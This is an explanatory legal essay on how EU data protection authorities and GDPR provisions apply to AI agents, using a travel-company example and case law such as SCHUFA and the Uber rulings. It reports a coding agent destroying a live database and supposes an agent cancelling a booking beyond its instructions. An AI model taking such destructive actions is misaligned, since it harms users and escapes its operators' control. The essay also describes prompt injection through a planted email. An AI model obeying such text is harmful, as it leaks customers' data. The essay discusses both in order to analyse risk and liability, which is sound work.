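# Data protection authorities as de facto regulators of AI agents

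## What are data protection authorities, and what would make them regulators of AI agents?

A data protection authority is an independent public body that enforces the law on how organisations handle information about people. It takes complaints, investigates companies and government departments, orders changes and, in many countries, imposes fines. In the European Union, these authorities enforce the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Their formal name in the regulation is "supervisory authority". The GDPR does not mention artificial intelligence. But AI agents, programs that can read a person's mail and act on their accounts, cannot work without personal information, so the companies behind them are already subject to these authorities.

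### Where the authorities came from

The parliament of the West German state of Hesse adopted the world's first data protection law on 7 October 1970, and Willi Birkelbach became the world's first data protection commissioner on 8 June 1971, according to a calendar of privacy history kept by the Global Privacy Assembly (2017), the worldwide association of data protection authorities. Alexander Roßnagel, a later Hessian commissioner, recalled at an anniversary event that legislators acted because they worried that electronic data processing would endanger citizens' privacy (*Schlusswort*, or closing remarks, 2022). The state parliament elects the commissioner, who then works independently, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *Hessian Data Protection Officer (HDSB)*.

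Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981, and the EU adopted a directive in 1995, which the GDPR later replaced. By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). An average of 5.4 new countries a year have passed one since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since 1973.

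More than 130 authorities now belong to the Global Privacy Assembly. Its *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) added members from Singapore, Jamaica, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia, including the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, found that 10 of the 14 jurisdictions it compared have a single dedicated enforcer. The United States has no general federal privacy law and no federal body created to enforce one. JD Supra reported, when the second US voting member joined the Assembly, that the two were the Federal Trade Commission, which is a consumer protection and competition agency, and California's privacy agency.

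Every EU member state must have at least one data protection authority. Germany has a federal authority and others for its states, including Berlin and Hamburg. The national authorities, together with those of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, make up the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidelines and settles disputes between its members. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), supervises the EU's own institutions. If a company operates in several countries, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment leads cases involving it. For several of the largest technology companies, that country is Ireland.

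### What the law covers and what the authorities may do

Four definitions in Article 4 of the GDPR matter most here. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including names, email addresses, location records and online identifiers. Processing means almost anything done with that data, such as collecting, storing, looking up, using, passing on or deleting it. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

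A dental practice might use an online booking service. The patients' names, phone numbers and appointment times are personal data, and a note about an abscess is health data, one of the special categories that get extra protection. A receptionist who opens a patient's record is processing that data. The practice is the controller because it decided to keep the records and what to use them for. The booking company is a processor because it stores the calendar on the practice's instructions. It would become a controller in its own right if it started using the patient list to advertise toothbrushes.

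A controller needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with that person, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must collect data for a stated purpose and collect no more than that purpose requires. It must also be able to show that it complies, so an authority can ask for proof instead of having to find a breach itself.

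Article 58 gives each authority three sets of powers. Its investigative powers let it demand any information it needs, audit a company, and enter the company's premises and inspect its equipment as national procedural law allows. Its corrective powers let it warn that a planned use of data is likely to be illegal, reprimand a company, order it to comply in a specified way by a specified date, have data erased, and limit or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Its advisory powers let it publish opinions on its own initiative and approve industry codes of conduct.

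Fines for breaching the duties on security, record-keeping or risk assessment can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching the basic principles, people's rights or an authority's order, the maximum is €20 million or 4%. A company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €4 billion. A software company may fear a ban more, since a ban can apply to a product before the company has earned anything from it.

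Data protection authorities do not choose all their own cases. Anyone whose data are involved can lodge a complaint, which the authority must handle, and can go to court if it does not. Companies can also challenge an authority's binding decisions in the national courts. Politicians, however, are supposed to have no say in individual cases. Members of an authority may not seek or take instructions from anybody, serve terms of at least four years, and can be removed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

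### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools, with limited human direction at each step. An ordinary chatbot answers in text, and the person who asked decides what to do with the answer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, identify three things that agents add to the underlying language models. First, the user sets the goal (goal autonomy), and the agent works out how to reach it and revises its approach as it learns more ("solution autonomy"). Second, the agent can use software tools and other AI systems as assistants. Third, it can act directly on the outside world, for example by starting transactions and making payments.

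Suppose someone types "move Thursday's dinner to next week". A chatbot could draft a message to the restaurant. An agent with access to the person's accounts might search the mailbox for the booking, find in the calendar that two friends are coming, ask them which evening suits, rebook, and pay a new deposit. If its memory lasts between sessions, it may also store the fact that one friend has coeliac disease for next time.

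Nearly every step in that errand involves processing personal data, much of it about people who never chose to use the agent. The agent has read, and perhaps recorded, the health condition of the friend with coeliac disease, who may not know the agent exists. Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission, raised this concern in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December.

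Solution autonomy also makes agents hard for any regulator to handle. Rules normally hold someone responsible on the assumption that they could foresee and control the risk. Reed and colleagues argue that, with an agent, the knowledge this requires is split among several parties. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, the firm that adapts it for a particular job is often smaller and less technically able, and the user knows the job but may know little about how the model can fail. Reed and colleagues also doubt that treating the agent like an employee solves this, because it does not make decisions the way a human does and nobody can reliably explain how it reached them.

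### The American precedent

A de facto regulator is a body whose decisions and guidance set the rules an industry follows, even though no law put it in charge of that industry. The standard example in privacy is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was founded in 1914 to keep competition fair. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) traces how it became the "de facto data protection authority" of the United States, which had no official one.

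The FTC became a privacy regulator gradually. Congress gave it power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, with advertising and dangerous products in mind. In 1995 Congress urged it to look at consumer privacy, and it began by encouraging companies to regulate themselves. Websites were publishing privacy policies, often without any legal duty to. The FTC treated these policies as promises and breaking them as deception, starting with the website host GeoCities in 1998. Private lawsuits might also have enforced the policies, but the few people who sued mostly lost because they could not prove damage. Meanwhile, Congress put the FTC in charge of new rules on children's data and the security of financial data. The EU's 1995 directive barred transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. A transatlantic deal in 2000 provided a way around this ban but needed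 an American enforcer, and the FTC took on that role.

The FTC had few resources for privacy enforcement. Solove and Hartzog counted about 45 people in its privacy division and just over 170 privacy complaints in more than fifteen years. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so there were hardly any court judgments. A settlement legally binds only the company that signs it, but privacy lawyers studied each one for clues to what the FTC would attack next, and over the years the terms grew so specific that they came to resemble rules. Companies also feared the consequences of being next. Of the 154 settlement orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 had parts that lasted twenty years, often with outside audits.

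Hoofnagle also regards the FTC's settlements as the most important regulation of information privacy in the United States, according to a 2016 review of his book *Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy*. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, still found them vital at a time when litigants were contesting the agency's powers in the Supreme Court. Most objections are to calling the settlements "law". The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* disputes that fifty-odd settlements on data security amount to common law, because the FTC's procedure is so different from a trial between two parties. That seems a fair point about legal theory, but it doesn't refute the practical claim, since companies can follow rules that no judge has approved. A better reason for caution is that the evidence is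 stronger on whether lawyers pay attention to the settlements than on whether companies change their products. Solove and Hartzog, for example, quote a leading privacy lawyer who reads every settlement on the day it appears.

European authorities are stronger than the FTC in some ways and weaker in others. They have much greater power to fine. The FTC has no general power to fine for a first offence, and its largest privacy fine at the time of the 2014 article was the $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012. Google's revenue the year before was $37.9 billion, so a ceiling of 4% of revenue would have allowed a fine of about $1.5 billion. Asked about a later settlement with Uber, Hartzog conceded that people call such outcomes a slap on the wrist compared to Europe, but added that "there's only so much the FTC can do" (Northeastern University's *Uber settles with FTC again, this time over 2014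 privacy breach*). European authorities also do not have to wait for a company to break a promise, because the GDPR's duties apply whatever the company's privacy policy contains.

The authorities' position is weaker than the FTC's was in other respects. The FTC was one agency covering a whole country, whereas the GDPR has dozens of enforcers who can disagree. FTC cases rarely reached a judge, so the agency's reading of the law usually stood, while European companies can and do appeal. The FTC also moved into an area that had no regulator. In Europe, the authorities already regulate personal data by statute, so they could be de facto regulators only of something beyond that, namely how far an agent may act alone and how a person must oversee it. The EU has a separate law for those questions, the AI Act of 2024, though it has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

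### Five tests

The case for data protection authorities as future regulators of AI agents starts with the breadth of the law they enforce. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argues that data protection rules have "the force and breadth to tackle harmful AI practices" because they are not tied to any one technology (Tech Policy Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes*). But breadth alone would not make the authorities the regulators of AI agents. For that, five things would have to be true.

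1. The law covers what agents do. Reading a mailbox is plainly processing of personal data. An agent that wipes a company's servers may do enormous harm without breaking any rule on personal data.
2. Firms change their agents because of it. A feature withdrawn, delayed or rebuilt after an authority stepped in would count. A new paragraph in a privacy policy would not, and neither would a change that the company was going to make anyway for commercial or security reasons.
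3. The authorities take one line. If the French and Italian authorities ask for different things, a company has no single rule to build to, and may shop for the mildest reading.
4. Regulators and firms elsewhere follow. They could do so by copying the European position into their own guidance, or by selling one version of a product everywhere because two cost more.
5. All this happens before AI-specific law applies. Once the AI Act's duties are in force, other bodies will have an explicit mandate over some of the same systems, and habits formed by then will be harder to dislodge.

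The first two tests matter most. A clear failure on either would disprove the claim, since an authority whose law misses most of what agents do, or whose decisions leave the products unchanged, is not regulating them. Failure on the fourth would only limit the claim to Europe. The third and fifth are matters of degree, because an industry can function with some disagreement among its regulators, and a rule that arrives late can still become established if nobody has offered a better one.

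## Which parts of an agent's behaviour does the GDPR cover, and which does it miss?

A travel company puts an AI agent in charge of its customer service inbox. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their bookings, keeps notes on their preferences, changes flights through an airline's reservation system and pays refunds. It opens a message from a customer called Marta, whose mother has had a hip operation. The two of them need to fly a week later than planned, with a wheelchair at both airports, and want a refund for the hotel.

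An agent might handle an emailed refund request in a minute or two, but the company's duties under the GDPR begin long before the agent opens the email and continue after it pays the refund.

### From the first email to the refund

Article 35 requires a company to carry out a written impact assessment before launch if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, particularly if it involves new technology. The company must describe what the agent will do with personal data and why, judge whether that is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its measures against them. An agent that reads health details in free text and then moves money would be hard to classify as low-risk.

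The description is the difficult part because, unlike a booking form, an agent has no fixed fields. Nobody at the company can list in advance what thousands of customers will put in their emails, or which old messages the agent will reopen to solve a new problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, concludes that impact assessments work best for agents when firms keep revising them as the agent runs. Article 35 leaves room for this, since it already requires a review when the risk changes. The company could also describe the agent's limits, such as which systems it can reach and what it logs, because it knows these in advance.

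Article 25 applies the same principle to the agent's design. By default, the agent should handle only the data each task needs. Helping Marta requires one booking, so the agent needs a lookup tool that returns a single record for a single reference number, not access to the whole customer database. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a British version of the GDPR, gives connections to unneeded databases as an example of a badly built agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, cites a draft European cybersecurity standard that makes a similar point. The standard's example is an email assistant that needs permission to read messages, but not to send or delete them.

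Reading Marta's email is processing, so the company needs a legal ground under Article 6. Her contract is the obvious one, since she bought a trip and has asked to change it. But in a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that processing on this ground must be objectively indispensable to the contract. Opening her latest message meets that test, but the company would need another ground, such as her consent, to search six years of her correspondence and guess what kind of hotel she likes.

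The hip operation and the wheelchair are health data, which Article 9 bars companies from using unless an exception applies, most often explicit consent. An agent can also produce sensitive data by inference. The Court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection, so a note that a customer always orders kosher meals may be protected too.

Article 13 obliges the company to tell Marta why it collects her data, on what legal basis, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. The company has to write that notice before the agent has decided how to carry out her task. The ICO warns that firms may state their purposes too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks. "Changing bookings at your request" is more informative than "helping you travel", which would cover almost anything. The narrower purpose also restricts what the company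 can later do with her data, under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5.

Then the agent saves a note to its memory that Marta likes aisle seats and travels with her mother, who uses a wheelchair. Keeping the seat preference may be defensible, but keeping the detail about the wheelchair is harder to justify once the trip is over, because Article 5 also requires the company to keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. If the marketing department later searches the notes for families who might buy medical insurance, that is a new purpose and needs its own justification.

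Marta can ask to see the data the company holds about her, and have it corrected or, in many cases, erased. In an ordinary database this takes one query, but an agent may have stored the same fact in a memory file, a summary and a log of its actions. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ICO's early thinking, warns that firms may struggle even to identify which data concern a given person.

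The airline needs two names, a booking reference, a new date and a request for assistance. If the agent pastes Marta's whole email into the remarks field, it tells the airline about the operation, and the company breaks the minimisation rule. Invented or inaccurate information can also spread through tools, databases and other agents, as Data Protection Report describes. Article 19 requires the company to pass corrections to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or disproportionate, and it can only do so if it knows who they are.

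Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and an agent that reads email can be attacked through its inbox. A stranger can send an email saying "forward the last fifty itineraries to this address", and the language model may follow the instruction as if it came from the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues point out that conventional product security standards cover matters such as authentication and encryption but not prompt injection, so a company could meet those standards and still be vulnerable.

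If the trick works, Article 33 gives the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An agent can also cause a breach without an attacker, for example by sending Marta's itinerary to another person with the same name. Reed and colleagues see a perverse incentive in regulation of this kind, because careful monitoring produces evidence against the firm while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. Pleading ignorance is a weaker defence under the GDPR than elsewhere, because a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is hard to do without logs.

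The refund itself raises the fewest questions, because the agent uses Marta's payment details for the reason she supplied them. If the agent refuses the refund, she might argue that the refusal was a solely automated decision, which Article 22 restricts.

### Who answers for the agent?

The agent itself cannot be legally responsible. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* notes that agents are not legal entities, even if the organisations using them try to blame them for errors. Responsibility could instead fall on the travel company, the provider of the language model or the suppliers of the tools.

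Reed and colleagues argue that the travel company is the controller because it chose software that would decide for itself why and how to process data. That choice was a decision about purposes and means, so the company is responsible for whatever the agent goes on to do with personal data.

They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. By their account, the Dutch data protection authority rejected the tax authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. The system scored people and did not plan or act, so the case supports the principle without showing how it applies to agents. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) is more relevant. The Court held that an organisation with a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for visitors' data, although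 it saw only anonymous statistics. The organisation had set up the page and chosen which kinds of visitor the statistics should cover. A travel company that selects an agent, connects it to an inbox and writes its instructions has done much more than the fan page's operator did.

But the travel company may lack some of the knowledge and control that responsibility normally assumes. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why it might not know about a risk in its own agent. A supplier may know about the risk and keep quiet for commercial reasons, the supplier may not have noticed it either, or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' parts interact, so that nobody can see it until the agent is running. In these cases, the company is responsible for problems it could neither foresee nor prevent.

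These two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the consequences the GDPR attaches to a breach. An authority can order the company to change the agent or switch it off without showing that anyone was at fault. Marta can claim compensation unless the company proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm. In *juris* (2024), the Court refused to excuse a firm merely because an employee had failed to follow instructions, and an agent's failure to do so looks like an even weaker excuse.

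A company's lack of knowledge does matter for fines, because the Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company can argue in its defence that it asked its supplier the right questions and received wrong answers. But if it connected an agent it did not understand to its payment system, the authority may regard the connection itself as negligent.

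Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. The GDPR's duties are formally absolute, but they argue that regulators are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance, and that no system of controls can eliminate risk. They conclude that the standard in practice is closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute liability. They think a company cannot meet this standard by reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards, and has to restrict by technical means what the agent can do.

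The GDPR covers a model provider only when the provider processes personal data. If the travel company sends Marta's email to a model that the provider hosts, the provider normally acts as a processor. It needs a contract with the company under Article 28, must keep the data secure and can be fined for its own failures. If it keeps the emails to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. But the GDPR puts no duty on anyone just for making a product, and its preamble says only that producers should be encouraged to take data protection into account. If the travel company instead runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own machines, the developer never handles Marta's email. It then has no duty to her under the GDPR for what the agent does with the email, even if it knows about the model's weaknesses.

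A tool supplier can be a processor or a controller. A firm that hosts the agent's memory on the travel company's instructions is a processor, while the airline is a controller because it keeps booking records for its own purposes. AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, the Spanish authority's guide, classifies suppliers in much the same way. This assumes that the company knows which tools the agent will use, but Nannini and colleagues describe agents that connect, while running, to tools outside their original catalogue. If the travel company's agent finds a visa-checking service and sends it two passports, the company has probably broken the law before any of its staff know about the service, because it has no contract with that service and may have no legal ground for sharing the data.

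Reed and colleagues want regulators to reach further up the supply chain. One template is British financial regulation, which requires firms that outsource their IT to make suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow audits. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Article 28 also gives the travel company audit rights over its processors, but it was not written to obtain what a developer knows about how its model fails. Reed and colleagues suggest that authorities could publish a list of the information firms should obtain, which would make it harder for suppliers to refuse. They also expect suppliers to resist making promises about an agent's conduct because it is unpredictable. Microsoft, itself a large AI supplier, funded their work, which if anything makes a proposal to regulate suppliers more credible.

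Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, another legal summary, reports that the ICO tends towards the same view. The ICO doubts that leaving governance to end users will always work, so suppliers may have to build controls into an agent before anyone deploys it.

### When the user is a private person

If Marta had her own agent search her mailbox for the booking and write to the travel company, she would need no legal ground for letting it read about her mother's hip, and would owe her mother no privacy notice. Article 2 of the GDPR exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, points out that without this exemption people would break the rules whenever they emailed about a friend or tagged one in a photo.

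The exemption is narrow, and most of the case law on it concerns identical wording in the GDPR's predecessor. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (2014) the Court refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Marta would lose the exemption if her agent posted her family travel diary on a public website, or if she worked for herself and used the agent for her clients' correspondence.

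The GDPR's household exemption does not cover the company that provides a personal agent. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to firms that provide the means for household processing. A company that decides how long the agent's memory lasts, or whether to train models on the user's mailbox, is a controller for those decisions. The ICO lists the concentration of personal information in such assistants as one of the new risks of agents.

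In the one remaining arrangement, Marta runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, for family matters only, and there may be nobody answerable for what it does. This may be the best option for privacy, since no company sees the data. But if the agent emails her mother's hospital letter to the wrong person, there is no controller for an authority to pursue.

### People who never dealt with the agent

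The people Marta mentioned in her email to the travel company also have rights. Her mother has never contacted the firm, and a friend Marta names as a possible third traveller may not know it exists. The company has no contract with the friend and no practical way to get consent before reading the email, which leaves legitimate interest as a legal ground.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, explain how this ground works in a comparable case, where AI developers collect people's details from websites. The developer must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override that interest. By that test, the agent can probably read the friend's name to answer Marta, but it probably can't build a profile of the friend in case they ever book a holiday.

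The mother's operation is a harder case, because legitimate interest cannot by itself justify the use of health data and Marta's consent cannot replace her mother's. A human clerk who reads the email has the same problem, but the clerk deals with the request and soon forgets about the hip, while an agent with long-term memory retains it unless somebody has designed the agent to forget.

Article 14 requires a controller to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else. The EDPB accepts that developers may skip individual notices where these would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The comparison with scraping only partly helps the travel company, because developers collect data about huge numbers of strangers, usually without contact details, while the travel company may well have an address for anyone who is flying. It has a stronger case for not notifying the friend,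 whom it knows only by name. The draft also recommends filters that remove unnecessary data before or after collection, and the company could use one to strip other people's details before the agent writes to its memory.

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) examines whether the sender of a message should have a say in who analyses it. The proposal was for an EU law on the confidentiality of communications, which legislators never adopted. The assessment recommends a household exception that would let Alice's provider analyse the emails Bob sends her without his agreement, provided that Alice specifically asked for the analysis and that it does not disproportionately affect other people's rights. This would suit a personal agent, since it would let the agent sort Alice's mail without letting the provider use Bob's messages for its own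 ends. Under the GDPR, an authority would have to reach that result case by case.

### Harms that involve no personal data

Nannini and colleagues sort AI agents into nine types by the job they do and list the main EU laws that each type triggers. The GDPR is listed for six of them, including customer service, recruitment and personal assistants, but not for agents that write code, run IT systems or do research. The paper calls GDPR compliance a near-universal obligation, which is fair for office work. But coding and IT agents are the ones whose mistakes can shut down a factory or a payment network.

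The GDPR covers an agent's deletion of data only when the data are personal. It does not apply if the travel company's IT agent deletes a database of flight schedules. If the agent deletes the bookings, the company has had a personal data breach, because the GDPR's definition covers accidental destruction and loss as well as leaks. Real databases tend to contain personal data. When a coding agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin in July 2025, it held records on more than 1,200 executives. A European authority with a case like that could examine the backups and the access rights, but could do nothing about the lost business.

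The GDPR does not cover unsafe code until somebody runs it on personal data, and then the firm running it has the duty of security. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover some makers of software products, and most of its requirements will apply from December 2027. But Nannini and colleagues found that none of the 26 product-specific standards planned under it is for AI agents.

An agent can manipulate share prices without using personal data, so such a case belongs to financial regulators. Agents could also harm markets without any manipulation. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may settle on the same trading strategy without colluding, and move markets faster than human traders do when they herd.

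Marta's request also involves a less obvious gap in the GDPR, which covers data extensively but has no general rule on which actions an agent may take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), distinguishes control over what a system may access from control over what it may do. In this scheme, access control settles only which data a system may reach. A separate check at the moment of action must cover what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take.

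If Marta asks only for new dates and the agent cancels the whole holiday, a data protection authority that wants to intervene has to object to how the agent handled personal data. It could argue, for example, that the agent relied on an inaccurate record or had access to more systems than it needed. Such arguments will often be available, but not when the record was right, the access was justified and the agent simply made a bad choice. Marta would then have to rely mainly on contract and consumer law.

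### Is the GDPR a "law of everything"?

*The law of everything* (2018), an influential paper by the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, argued instead that the definition of personal data had become so wide that it would soon cover almost all information. Data can "relate to" a person through their content, the purpose for which someone uses them, or their effect on the person. Purtova's example was a street in Eindhoven fitted with sensors, where a project gathered weather and other data to predict and influence visitors' behaviour. Given that purpose, even rainfall data can be personal data. She worried that duties as demanding as the GDPR's could not work if they applied to everything, so she proposed focusing on the harms that information causes instead of the concept of personal data.

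The example seems less unusual when applied to AI agents. When the travel agent checks the forecast to decide whether to move Marta's flight, the forecast affects her, so by Purtova's reasoning it becomes her personal data.

A wide definition of personal data need not mean that every GDPR duty applies in full to every piece of information. Many of the duties depend on risk, so a weather reading in a log needs little protection and no impact assessment of its own. The Court of Justice has also limited the consequences of the definition. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that the right to correct inaccurate data does not let the candidate correct wrong answers. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025) it held that data stripped of names are not always personal data for every recipient. These limits answer the charge that the law is absurd better than the charge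 that it is unworkable, because someone still has to decide, for each log entry, what the risk is and who could identify the person.

Even Purtova's reading would widen only the range of data the GDPR covers. It would bring the weather forecast, the tool calls and most of the logs within an authority's reach, but it would not give the authority a rule on when an agent may cancel a holiday.

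## Does the GDPR require a human to oversee an agent's decisions?

The GDPR's one rule on what a machine may decide alone is Article 22, which gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European authorities apply this version today, though the EU may rewrite it. Many other countries have a looser rule or none.

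### What Article 22 prohibits

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that the rule applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

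If the travel company's agent turns down Marta's refund and no employee looks at her request, the decision is solely automated. Whether its effect is significant depends on the facts. Losing €40 for a missed breakfast probably isn't significant, but losing €3,000 might be.

A company may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In all three cases, the person must be able to give their side, contest the outcome and have a human step in. The software may use special category data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

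Article 22 therefore leaves a company two ways to use an agent for important decisions. It can involve a person before a decision takes effect, or it can rely on an exception and have someone available to review the decision afterwards.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which a company can breach even if nobody complains. Although the article is worded as a "right", it does not protect only people who invoke it, as the right to object in Article 21 does. The Court reasoned that the GDPR authorises such automated decisions only in the listed exceptions. That list would make little sense if automated decisions were lawful until someone objected. The Court also pointed to the article's purpose, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. A right to object would do little to protect people who never learn that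 their decision was automated.

Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, calls the article a "qualified prohibition". On this reading, an authority can investigate a company's agent without waiting for a victim, and the company has to show that an exception applies.

### A credit score can be a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted the errors erased. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, so she went to court.

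The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders draw "strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

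Authorities have since used the ruling. In October 2023 an Austrian consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, at 13:25, received a welcome message at 13:29 and a rejection at 13:30, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The supplier relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the Austrian authority found no human involvement and, in September 2025, barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent. KSV1870 could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the consumer. The supplier could use the exception, but the authority reprimanded it for explaining too little. The ban does not stop KSV1870 from scoring other people.

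In the same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had sent boilerplate to people who asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications.

### What the company has to explain

Another Austrian case settled how much a company must explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score suggesting very good credit.

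In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated credit assessment had used her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not do, because an ordinary person could not follow it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

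The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is difficult for an agent built on a language model. The model can readily generate reasons for its decision, but Reed and colleagues warn that these need have no connection with the truth. The CJEU also said that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. A company could meet the standard more safely by limiting the agent to stated criteria and logging which ones it applied, or by rerunning the case with one fact changed, preferably several times.

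### When a reviewer doesn't count

A European court had the chance to examine the role of human reviewers closely in a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the software applied dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts besides the software's findings.

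On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in the cases of three of the four drivers. It found that Uber's human reviews, which the lower court had accepted, were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The reviewers worked in Kraków, and Uber could not give the court an example of them speaking to a driver between an initial warning and a final decision (WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Uber also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear, as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reported.

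The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. The ruling does not require an interview.

The court decided two related cases on the same day, one of them against Uber's rival Ola. It found that allocating rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud could also be automated decisions (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights*). The drivers were therefore entitled to know the factors behind those decisions and the approximate weight of each. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, Metikoš (2023) objects that people need an explanation just as much when an algorithm plays a crucial part and a human approves the result. Metikoš prefers the approach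 of the Austrian authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a partly automated decision. Under the Dutch reading, adding a human reviewer frees a company from both the prohibition and the duty to explain, which gives it an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little.

Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a district court found that it had supplied only more detail about the human reviews, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

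In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequately informing them. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) called it the second-largest GDPR fine so far and reported that Uber would appeal. A foundation acting for drivers has also sued over automated pay and ride allocation. The summary of its claim, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the foundation's data now earn less per hour, but no court has ruled on this.

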